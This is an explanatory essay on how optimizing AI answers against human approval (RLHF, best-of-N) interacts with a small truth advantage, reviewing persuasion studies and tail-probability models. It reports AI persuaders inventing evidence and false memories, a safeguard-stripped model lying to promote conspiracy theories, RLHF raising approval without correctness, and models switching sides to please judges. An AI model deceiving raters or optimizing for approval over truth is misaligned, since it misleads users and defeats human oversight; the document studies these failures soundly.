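# What a Partial Truth Advantage Implies for Optimizing AI Answers Against Human Approval

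## Approval, correctness and what a partial truth advantage is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on human judgments of their output. It is one of several stages that follow a language model's initial training on text. People compare or score the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to write the kind they favoured. The training signal is approval, meaning the score or preference that a human rater, or a model that imitates raters, gives an answer. An answer can win approval without being correct, although the two often go together.

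Suppose that raters see pairs of answers to factual questions, one correct and one incorrect, and prefer the correct answer 55 times in 100. If a developer then trains a model hard to please these raters, the model might learn to answer correctly all the time, because the raters prefer correct answers more often than not. But they also prefer the incorrect answer 45 times in 100, so the model might instead learn whatever those 45 answers had in common.

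### How approval becomes a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. A developer first trains a language model to answer questions and follow instructions, then collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and finally adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

Raters can rate a single answer, for example from 1 to 5, or rank answers by choosing between them, sometimes adding how strongly they prefer one. Rankings are more common. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer the rater chose and which they rejected.

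The reward model is itself a language model, altered so that it outputs one number for a question and its answer. The standard version rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer i to answer j depends only on the difference between their scores, r(i) and r(j):

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. When two answers' scores differ by 0.20, raters prefer the higher-scoring one about 55 times in 100, and when they differ by 1, about 73 times in 100. If being correct adds 0.20 to an answer's score and a warm tone adds 0.50, raters would prefer a warm incorrect answer to a plain correct one about 57 times in 100.

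The reward model then replaces the raters, because it can score far more answers than people could read. Developers optimize against it in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N candidate answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

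Reinforcement learning can push a model to produce text that scores well but reads badly, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure this movement by KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. Training then aims to maximize the reward score minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the weight of the penalty. Lambert derives the distribution that maximizes this quantity, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to add up to one. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimization.

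KL divergence can also be calculated for best-of-N. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate it as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. They warn against using it to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning, which needs far more KL divergence for a similar effect. Below, "optimization pressure" means how hard a developer selects or trains for approval, whether through a larger N or a longer and less restrained training run.

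### Why raters stand in for the truth

Some requests have no correct answer. Lambert's example is a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where the only thing to measure is which one the reader prefers. Other questions have a correct answer, but finding it for every training example would take too much work.

For this reason, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: the correctness the developer wants, the rating a person gives under time pressure, and the automatic reward that stands in for that rating during training. In the paper's reading task, establishing correctness took more work than giving a rating. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and three to five people with no time limit had established the right answers, while the raters had three minutes.

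In their programming task, the raters had ten minutes. During a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had an average of 34. The researchers therefore built a reward that checked only the two simplest tests. It had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' judgments, compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. The difficulty is that this reward modeled the raters well, even though an incorrect program could earn it.

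There are two gaps, one between the reward model and the raters and another between the raters and the truth. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and its source of labels, with a large reward model supplying the labels in place of people. They list the other gap as a limitation, noting that human labellers may choose options that only appear to match what they want. A reward model that predicted the raters' choices perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Preference labels are also relative, so when both answers in a pair are wrong, the rater still picks one and the reward model learns from that choice.

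### The truth advantage

The truth advantage is how much higher a given judge scores true answers than false ones, other things equal. Without that condition, a true answer that is also longer and better written may owe its score to the writing. A partial truth advantage is positive on average but small, and it is absent or reversed for some questions, raters or forms of answer.

The simplest way truth advantages differ is in size. The advantage is small if people prefer the correct answer to an incorrect one 55 times in 100, and large if they prefer it 90 times in 100. Experiments have produced different estimates of its size in practice.

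Robustness is how much of the truth's advantage remains when someone searches for exceptions to it. A developer can learn little about robustness from a figure of 55 in 100 measured on ordinary answers, because nobody selected those answers to persuade raters. Among a million false answers to the same question, there may be one that raters prefer to the truth 80 times in 100.

The distribution of the edge is how it varies across questions, raters and answer forms. Raters might prefer the correct answer 55 times in 100 on every question, or 75 times in 100 on half the questions and 35 times in 100 on the other half, for the same average. If the edge is uniform, adding raters makes a majority vote more accurate on every question, and the majority of 1,001 independent raters would choose correctly more than 99 times in 100. With the split edge, the same majority would almost certainly be right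 on half the questions and wrong on the rest.

### Rating, belief shift and verdict

Studies of persuasion and oversight measure different responses, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another.

A rating is a judgment of how good an answer is, so tone, length and clarity legitimately count toward it. RLHF uses ratings, and a choice between two answers is one too, because the rater is asked to pick the better answer.

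A belief shift is a change in how confident a person is in a claim after reading or talking. It depends on how confident they were at the start. Someone whose confidence in a true claim rises from 20% to 40% has moved toward the truth but still thinks the claim is probably false. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), truth and falsehood were equally persuasive when people began with low confidence. Truth was more persuasive only when people were already confident in it, and only through conversation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also separates persuasion toward correct answers from persuasion toward incorrect ones, and its comparison of AI and human persuaders gave different results for the two.

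A verdict is a decision about which of two answers is correct. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) converts verdicts into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, and measures the truth advantage as a debater's rating when arguing for the correct answer minus its rating when arguing for the incorrect one. Elo and Bradley-Terry scores are the same model in different units, so an answer preferred 55 times in 100 has a lead of about 35 Elo points. Approval and verdicts can be scored with the same arithmetic, but they are not interchangeable, because a judge can find an answer pleasant and helpful, rate it highly, and still decide that the other answer is correct.

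### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this history.

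*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail when it is optimized, all of which can apply to rater approval. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the answer with the highest approval also selects for rating errors in its favour, so that answer tends to be worse than its score suggests. In extremal Goodhart, hard optimization produces answers unlike any the raters compared before, and the old link between approval and correctness may not hold for them. In causal Goodhart, raters come to like citations because careful answers happen to contain them, so a model can gain approval by adding citations without answering more carefully. In adversarial Goodhart, the system that writes the answers has some goal other than correctness and exploits what raters do and do not check.

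Manheim and Garrabrant also classify problems caused by incentives as adversarial. They call such a problem a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. RLHF resembles the bounty because the developer rewards the measure, which creates a motive to game it.

The effect on a small edge depends on the variant of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues show that if the true quality of answers and the error in the measure are independent and normally distributed, true quality keeps rising with the measured score, only more slowly. In that case, regressional Goodhart weakens the edge without reversing it. They attribute the decline in true quality they observed under strong optimization mainly to extremal Goodhart. Strong selection draws from the tail, the part of a distribution far above its average, so much depends on how common very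 large errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that more optimization can become useless or harmful when such errors are common enough.

### One answer, one adviser or two

RLHF is ordinarily a form of single-answer optimization. The model gives an answer, a rater or reward model scores it, and nobody in the process gains by pointing out the answer's faults. The rater or reward model therefore has to do any checking alone.

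In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer to a judge, who may ask questions before deciding. Khan and colleagues assigned their consultants the correct answer in half the cases and the incorrect one in the other half, so the judge could not simply trust the consultant. The consultants could read a story that the judges could not see. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so the outcome depends on whether the truth is easier to argue for.

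In debate, two advisers defend opposing answers, and each gains when the judge picks its side. In the version Khan and colleagues used, both advisers wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, after reading each other's arguments from any earlier rounds. Each adviser can reply to the other's false claims and gains by exposing them.

The judge may be frozen or trained in any of these arrangements. A frozen judge stays fixed while others optimize against it, so a trick that works once keeps working. If the judge is trained, it learns from the arguments it meets, and the trick may stop working.

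### Two expectations about amplification

The optimistic view is that optimization amplifies whatever the judge rewards, so even a slight preference for truth is enough if training applies it many thousands of times. Khan and colleagues found some support for this in debate. As debaters became more persuasive, their advantage when arguing for the correct answer grew, and judges became more accurate.

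The pessimistic view starts from the same amplification. An average describes typical answers, but optimization looks for the highest-scoring ones, which may be the ones judges get wrong. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF raised human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across their three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. Khan and colleagues similarly found that optimizing the lone adviser in consultancy for persuasiveness made judges less accurate.

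Lambert's formula for penalized training can produce either result. In one example, a model gives correct and incorrect answers equally often. Correct answers score 0.20 and incorrect ones score 0, so a correct answer wins about 55 of 100 comparisons. If one answer in every 1,000 is an incorrect one with convincing invented evidence, and it scores 0.50, correct answers' average advantage falls only from 0.200 to 0.199.

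| Penalty weight β | Correct answers after training, no exception | Correct answers after training, one exception in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 88% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 55% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With light optimization the exception hardly matters, and a developer who stopped there would see the model improve. But strong optimization shifts nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answer, however rare it was at the start. The numbers are invented, and with real raters there may be fewer such exceptions or many more. The disagreement is over how often the highest-scoring answer a model can produce is false, and whether an opponent's reply would lower its score.

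## How large the advantage is before human judges

To measure how much the truth helps an adviser, researchers need the same adviser to argue for both correct and incorrect answers before similar judges. Many persuasion studies test only one direction, usually whether an AI system can talk people out of a false belief, but the experiments below tested both. The researchers told the advisers to be persuasive but didn't train them on the judges' approval or select their best answers, so the results show roughly how large the truth's advantage is before a developer starts optimizing for approval.

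### Correct and incorrect advice in a quiz

The main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* had 1,242 participants in the United States. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two answer choices each, and the other 354 acted as persuaders. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, and the rest discussed each question in an online chat with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. Quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful and that their partner might be an AI. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

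One question was whether Charles Darwin made his scientific voyage on the Beagle. When Claude had to argue that he didn't, it wrote that the ship was HMS Endeavour and that it remembered this from a history of science class.

The researchers measured compliance, or how often quiz takers chose the answer their persuader had argued for. With Claude, compliance was 88.6% when it argued for the correct answer and 45.7% when it argued for the incorrect one. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. The truth appears to have a large advantage, about 43 percentage points with Claude and 50 with humans.

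However, a persuader who said nothing would have had a similar advantage. Quiz takers who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly, so a silent persuader would have had a compliance rate of about 70% when assigned the correct answer and about 30% when assigned the incorrect one. This gap is about 40 points, so most of the observed gap in compliance comes from what people knew or guessed before anyone argued with them.

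Comparing accuracy with the solo group removes this head start. Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points, to 82.4%, and its deceptive arguments lowered it by 15.1 points, to 55.1%. Human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 points when truthful and lowered it by the same amount when deceptive. By this measure, the human persuaders had no truth advantage, and Claude was slightly more effective when arguing for the wrong answer, though the 2.9-point difference between its two effects could easily be due to chance, given their standard errors of 2.0 and 2.6 points.

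About a third of the questions asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the researchers gave persuaders the recent trend and treated it as the correct answer when they calculated compliance. They calculated accuracy from what later happened, which is why accuracy under truthful persuasion is lower than compliance.

When a developer trains a model on approval, raters' prior knowledge still gives true answers part of their advantage. A rater who knows about the Beagle, for example, will probably mark down an answer that denies it. But this part of the advantage is smallest on the questions raters find hardest. The accuracy changes are a better guide to what an argument adds when the rater is unsure.

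### Stronger persuaders and the ceiling

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, with a compliance rate 3.5 points higher when it argued for correct answers and 10.3 points higher when it argued for incorrect ones. A follow-up experiment used another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. People answering alone scored 75.3%. DeepSeek's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and its deceptive arguments lowered it by 17.5 points. On the kinds of question that both experiments used, DeepSeek was more persuasive than humans when deceiving but not when arguing for the truth.

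Part of this pattern may arise because accuracy started at 70.2%, so it could rise by at most 29.8 points but fall by 70.2. This explanation is simpler than the idea that greater persuasive skill mainly helps falsehood, which the results might also suggest. For example, one question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong", and even a very good argument for Neil Armstrong could hardly improve on the answers people would have given anyway. The researchers mention this ceiling as a limitation of their design and suggest using harder questions, with solo accuracy closer to 50%.

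In the Bradley-Terry model, an argument adds a fixed amount to an answer's score, which allows a rough correction for the ceiling. Adding 0.69 to the correct answer's lead raises accuracy from 50% to 67%, but only from 90% to 95%. Claude's truthful arguments shifted scores by about 0.69 and its deceptive ones by about 0.65. For human persuaders, the figures are 0.41 and 0.35. In both cases, truthful and deceptive arguments had almost equal effects, with a very small edge for the truth. DeepSeek's figures are 0.51 and 0.80, so the ceiling doesn't seem to explain all of its greater success at deception. These figures come from averages over questions of very different difficulty, so only large differences between them are informative.

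The choice of questions can also determine whether the same model, with the same instructions, shows a small edge for truth or for falsehood. When the researchers left out 12 questions that more than 90% of the solo group had answered correctly, Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 15.3 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 10.9. When they instead left out the forecasts, truthful arguments raised accuracy by about 14 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 19.

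The advantage of truthful arguments grew somewhat over the quiz when Claude was the persuader. Compliance with its deceptive arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question, or roughly 14 points between the first question and the tenth, while compliance with its truthful arguments showed no significant fall. Compliance with human persuaders did not fall for either kind of argument. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance on later questions was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. People seem to have learned to distrust Claude only after noticing that it was wrong about something.

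A developer who judged Claude by how confident quiz takers felt would have wrongly concluded that it helped them. Those who talked to Claude were 78.9% confident in their answers on average, compared with 66.5% for those who worked alone. But their overall accuracy was about 69%, slightly below that of the solo group, because half of Claude's arguments were deceptive.

### Arguments for and against conspiracy theories

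One way to reduce the head start is to choose claims that each person is undecided about. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with a total of 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against a theory is a good but imperfect stand-in for arguing for the truth.

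In Study 1, 1,092 participants talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been further trained to remove nearly all safeguards and was allowed to lie and invent evidence. Average confidence in the theories, initially 55, rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for them and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against them. The difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from about 1 point in favour of the true side to 4 points in favour of the false side. This interval is hard to reconcile with a large truth advantage in average persuasion.

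Study 2 repeated the experiment with 814 participants and the standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place. The model promoted the theories just as readily. Confidence rose by 11.9 points when it argued for them and fell by 12.9 when it argued against them. The difference between the two effects was again not significant.

The model made more false claims when it promoted the theories than when it argued against them. An automated check classed 26.5% of its factual claims as clearly false when it promoted them and 11.8% when it argued against them in Study 1, and 22.8% and 4.5% in Study 2. Participants either didn't notice the extra false claims or didn't penalize the model for them enough to change the average result. When a third experiment told the model to use only accurate arguments, the false side became much less persuasive, but this instruction restricted the answers rather than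 changing how people judged them.

The true side seems to persuade people through evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had an AI argue against conspiracy theories and removed possible causes of its persuasiveness one at a time. Shortening the answers, telling people that the AI wanted to persuade them, or replacing the conversation with a single message made little difference. The AI became substantially less persuasive only when it was told to avoid factual evidence and arguments. They tested only the true side, but if people respond to what looks like evidence, an adviser who can invent it may be just as persuasive, which would fit the nearly equal averages in Studies 1 and 2.

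### What a correction reversed

After the final questions, participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory learned that the AI had misled them. They then had a second conversation, in which another copy of the model corrected the false claims. One participant in Study 2 was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

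On average, the correction lowered confidence by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 points in Study 2, leaving it 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. The false beliefs were therefore easy to reverse, at least immediately afterwards and when people were clearly told that the earlier AI had been misleading.

This doesn't show that true beliefs are harder to dislodge, because participants who had heard the case against a theory didn't then hear a reply in its favour, which leaves nothing to compare the correction with. The false argument may also have kept some of its effect after the correction. People who heard only the case against the theory in Study 1 ended 12.1 points below their starting confidence, about twice the drop among people who heard the false case and then its correction. But the second conversation was meant to correct particular claims, not to argue against the theory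 as a whole.

### Average shifts, large shifts and ratings

Neither side had a clear edge on average in Study 1, but large changes were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. Confidence moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of them, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for their theory. Arguing for a theory more often produced small changes, persuading many people that it might have some merit, while arguing against it persuaded a smaller number to mostly give it up.

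Another ceiling effect may explain part of this difference. Someone whose confidence starts at 55 can rise by at most 45 points but can fall by 55, and someone who starts at 65 can't rise by 40. Costello and colleagues made the comparison after seeing the data and suggest only that there may be a truth advantage for large changes of belief.

The ratings favoured the false side. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants in Study 1 rated the model's arguments 4.11 on average when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. If those ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of the false side would be higher than one of the true side about 59 times in 100. In Study 2 the corresponding figure is 58. Both figures are slightly larger than the edge of 55 in 100 imagined at the start of the previous section, which favoured the true side.

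Participants in Study 1 also found the false side more collaborative and more informative. They gave it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.14 for the true side. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. Participants didn't see either side as significantly more biased.

These ratings are the closest thing in the experiment to the approval used in RLHF, and a developer who trained on them would reward the false side. But the ratings may depend more on whether the model agreed with participants than on whether its position was false. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued against the theory was also challenging their judgment. If they had picked true claims that they half believed, the true side might have benefited from agreeing with them.

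A fourth measure favoured the truth. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. Hearing the case against a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while hearing the case for it had little effect. People apparently became privately more confident in a theory without becoming much more willing to promote it.

The 16% and 7% describe a tail of people, while best-of-N draws from a tail of candidate answers, so these figures don't by themselves show what strong optimization would do. Suppose every participant had received the same message and 16% of them were unusually easy to persuade. The large shifts would still appear, but a developer would have no better message to select. In fact, each participant had a different conversation, so the results mix differences between people with differences between answers. To separate them, researchers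 would need the same judges to score many answers to the same question.

### Differences between models

Study 4 tested whether these results held for several frontier models with their normal safeguards, again with instructions that allowed them to lie. Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage across the models. The clearest exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories.

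A refusal of this kind protects users, but it provides little evidence about the truth advantage. If a model won't write the false answer, the judge can't compare it with the true one. Had the judge seen both, they might still have preferred the false answer. This matters for training because further training can change how readily a model writes misleading answers.

### Arguing for what a model already believes

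In the experiments so far, the instructions decided which side a model took. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue better for positions they already hold. The study used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. These questions have no agreed correct answer, so the study compares belief with disbelief rather than truth with falsehood. Its judges were also language models, so it can only supplement the results from people.

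The researchers asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded each question and discarded it if any of the four models changed its answer, which left 145 of the 300 questions. The models argued both for and against their own answers, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the exchanges.

All four models had higher Elo ratings in debate when they defended the side they believed. They also won more often in consultancy, where there was no opponent. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without being told which side the writer believed, it preferred those that went against the writer's belief. It judged them to be clearer and more relevant, and to cite more evidence.

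Carro and colleagues suggest that the difference may resemble human lying, which takes effort and often produces more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI systems. Alternatively, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared the debaters' opinions. It usually chose the same side whoever argued for it, and average agreement across its repeated judgments was 77.7% in consultancy and about 85% in debate. If its opinions resembled the debaters', the side they believed would win more often even if they argued both sides equally well. The quiz takers' prior knowledge had the same effect on compliance.

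The models also didn't always use their advantage. In part of the study, they could choose which side to defend after reading a description of a judge, whose views the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own. They often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but rarely switched when they had no description. An AI adviser may therefore argue better for what it believes and still choose to defend the view the judge prefers.

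### The measurements compared

The table gives the figure for the true side first. In the study of models' beliefs, the questions had no correct answer, so the direction refers to the side the model believed.

| Setting | Measure | Size | Direction of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Compliance | 88.6% and 45.7% | Truth, mostly from prior knowledge |
| Quiz, human persuaders | Compliance | 85.1% and 35.4% | Truth, mostly from prior knowledge |
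| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Change in accuracy | +12.2 and −15.1 points | Falsehood, within chance |
| Same, without the 12 easiest questions | Change in accuracy | +15.3 and −10.9 points | Truth |
| Quiz, human persuaders | Change in accuracy | +7.8 and −7.8 points | None |
| Quiz, DeepSeek v3 | Change in accuracy | +8.3 and −17.5 points | Falsehood, partly a ceiling |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4o without safeguards | Average belief shift toward the side argued | 12.1 and 13.6 points | None that is significant |
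| Conspiracy theories, standard GPT-4o | Average belief shift toward the side argued | 12.9 and 11.9 points | None that is significant |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4o without safeguards | People who shifted by 40 points or more | 16% and 7% | Truth |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4o without safeguards | Rating of arguments, from 1 to 5 | 3.84 and 4.11 | Falsehood |
| Matters of opinion, model judge | Verdicts | Higher Elo for all four models | Side the model believed |
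| Matters of opinion, model judge | Quality of single arguments | Preferred for all four models on clarity and relevance | Side the model did not believe |

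## Choosing the top-rated answer when true answers have a small average edge

Best-of-N sampling keeps only the candidate with the highest approval, so its accuracy depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers among the very highest scores, not on true answers' average edge. A simple model with two score distributions shows why the same small edge can make the chosen answers better, worse or no different.

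### The odds that a high-scoring answer is correct

Suppose an AI model writes many candidate answers to one question, and a share p of them are correct. The approval scores of correct answers follow one distribution, and those of wrong answers follow another. A developer then discards every answer that scores below a threshold t. Out of 1,000 candidates, 1,000 × p are correct, and 1,000 × p × P(score > t, if correct) of those remain. The number of wrong answers that remain is 1,000 × (1 − p) × P(score > t, if wrong). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a remaining answer is correct:

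odds = p / (1 − p) × P(score > t, if correct) / P(score > t, if wrong)

Selection multiplies the odds that an answer is correct, p/(1 − p), by the ratio of the two tail probabilities. If 3% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones score above the threshold, this tail ratio is 1.5, and a model that started with 50% correct answers ends with 60%.

The average edge is a poor guide to the tail ratio at a high threshold because it mostly reflects answers below that threshold. Only about 2% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer include an answer from the top 1% of its group, while best-of-100 usually picks an answer from the top few percent.

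In best-of-N, the developer keeps a single answer with some score s. The odds that it is correct are p/(1 − p) times the ratio of the two probability densities at s, rather than the ratio of the probabilities of scoring above s. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that as N grows, accuracy approaches the share of answers at the very top of the scale that are correct, provided that this share converges, so the average edge doesn't appear in the limit.

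### The same edge with different errors

In the examples below, half the candidates are correct (p = 0.5), and being correct adds 0.2 to an answer's score. The rest of the score is error, which includes everything else that affects approval and has a standard deviation of 1. Correct answers therefore have an average edge of 0.2 standard deviations.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 55.6% of the time, close to the 55 in 100 imagined in the first section. The correlation between correctness and approval is only about 0.10. At a score of s, the ratio of correct to wrong answers is e^(0.2s − 0.02), which keeps growing as s rises. At 2.5, roughly the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution, 62% of answers are correct. At 3.85, roughly the highest of 10,000 draws, 68% are. Among all answers above those scores, 63%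 and 69% are correct.

Stronger selection always helps in this case, as the optimistic view predicts, but slowly. The share of correct answers reaches 90% only at a score of about 11.1, and fewer than one answer in 10^27 would score that high.

With exponential errors, stricter selection stops helping almost at once. The chance that an exponential error exceeds a given value falls by the same proportion each time that value rises by a fixed amount, so a bonus of 0.2 makes correct answers e^0.2, or 1.22, times as likely to pass any threshold above 0.2. Correct answers therefore make up 55% of the answers above the threshold, whether the developer keeps half of the candidates or one in a million.

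Power-law errors make very large values much more common. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is proportional to 1/x³. The tail ratio is then (t/(t − 0.2))³. At a threshold of 1.35, which nearly every correct answer passes, 62% of the remaining answers are correct. At a threshold of 10, which about one candidate in 630 passes, 51.5% are correct, and at 100, 50.2% are. An answer with a very high score almost always has a very large error, so the extra 0.2 for being correct makes no practical difference. Light selection therefore improves accuracy more than strong selection, which gradually returns it to where it started.

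### When wrong answers vary more

So far, scoring errors have had the same distribution for correct and wrong answers. Now suppose that both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, but the standard deviation is 1.2 times as large for wrong answers. Correct answers still score 0.2 higher on average, and they win 55.1% of random pairs, compared with 55.6% when the spreads are equal. Researchers would need more than 100,000 comparisons in each case to distinguish these two rates reliably.

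Among the highest scores, though, wrong answers outnumber correct ones. About 1.1% of correct answers score above 2.5, compared with 1.9% of wrong ones, so only 37% of the answers above that threshold are correct. Above 3.85, only 16% are correct. At exactly 2.5 and 3.85, the shares are higher, at 43% and 21%, because they exclude the scores above those points, where a larger proportion of answers are wrong. Correct answers fall below half of those above the threshold once it passes 1.2, and below half of those at a given score once that score passes about 1.9.

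| Errors in approval | Correct above 2.5 | Correct above 3.85 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal spread | 63% | 69% | 100% |
| Exponential | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Power law | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Normal, wrong answers vary 1.2 times as much | 37% | 16% | 0% |

Exponential and power-law errors are always positive here, so a given threshold isn't equally selective in every row. This makes the limits easier to compare than the middle columns.

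For the two normal cases, averaging over all the scores that the winning answer might have gives the accuracy of best-of-N itself.

| Candidates (N) | Equal spread | Wrong answers vary 1.2 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 58% | 49% |
| 100 | 62% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 13% |

A developer who tested only best-of-2 would see almost the same improvement in both cases. By N = 100, choosing the top-rated answer is clearly better than picking at random in one case and clearly worse in the other.

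*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes this pattern, in which correct answers have the higher average score and wrong answers the wider spread. It estimates the N at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one:

N* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

With a difference of 0.2 in both, N* is about 1.6, so the problem starts at a very small N. If wrong answers varied only 1.1 times as much as true ones, N* would be about 7, and at 1.05 times, it would be about 3,000. Doubling the truth's edge has the same effect on N* as halving the extra spread. The formula is an approximation. In the last case, the two tails actually cross at a threshold that only about one answer in 32,000 passes. Even so, a difference in spread that few rating studies could detect can determine whether best-of-1,000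 helps.

### Why the spreads might differ

Ratings of wrong answers may vary more than ratings of correct ones, partly because the writer of a wrong answer has more freedom. A correct answer to a question about history has to fit what happened, and the best evidence for it may be dull or hard to follow. Someone defending a wrong answer can invent whichever quotation, statistic or personal memory suits the rater. Many of these answers will be clumsy and score badly, but a few may be more convincing than anything an honest writer could offer.

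Wrong answers might also vary less in score than correct ones. Many may repeat the same misconception and receive similar scores, while correct answers range from a bare statement to a complete demonstration. If raters can check the demonstration, it may score higher than any wrong answer. Costello and colleagues' finding that very large changes of belief were more common on the true side fits this possibility, although it concerns extreme changes among people rather than extreme scores among answers.

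The overall spread of scores can also mislead. If wrong answers vary more only because some are absurd and score very low, the extra variation doesn't make best-of-N more likely to select a wrong answer. The normal model can't represent this case because its two tails always widen together. With real answers, a developer would have to examine the high scores directly.

Iyengar did this for language models used as judges, analyzing verdicts from eight of them on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so many wrong answers were not just borderline cases that the judges happened to overrate.

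He also compared two ways of choosing an answer, and which one worked better depended on the kind of question. On MATH-500, picking the candidate with the highest score from Weaver, a system that combines many automatic judges, gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, picking the highest-scoring candidate gave only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's verdict.

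### Approval as a pass or a fail

Some raters only accept or reject an answer, and software tests work the same way. Two rates then describe the rater. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the rater accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts. If the developer picks at random among the accepted answers, accuracy approaches

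p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

as N grows. This is the threshold formula again, but with a threshold that the developer can't raise. Once one answer has passed, further candidates add nothing, because an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct when it has more rivals.

For example, suppose a rater accepts 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, and half the candidates are correct. With one candidate, the developer gets an accepted correct answer 30% of the time, and often gets no accepted answer. With five candidates, the chance of an accepted correct answer rises to 53.5%, but adding more candidates never raises it above 54.5%. To do better, the developer needs a rater who accepts fewer wrong answers relative to correct ones, or a model that produces fewer wrong answers.

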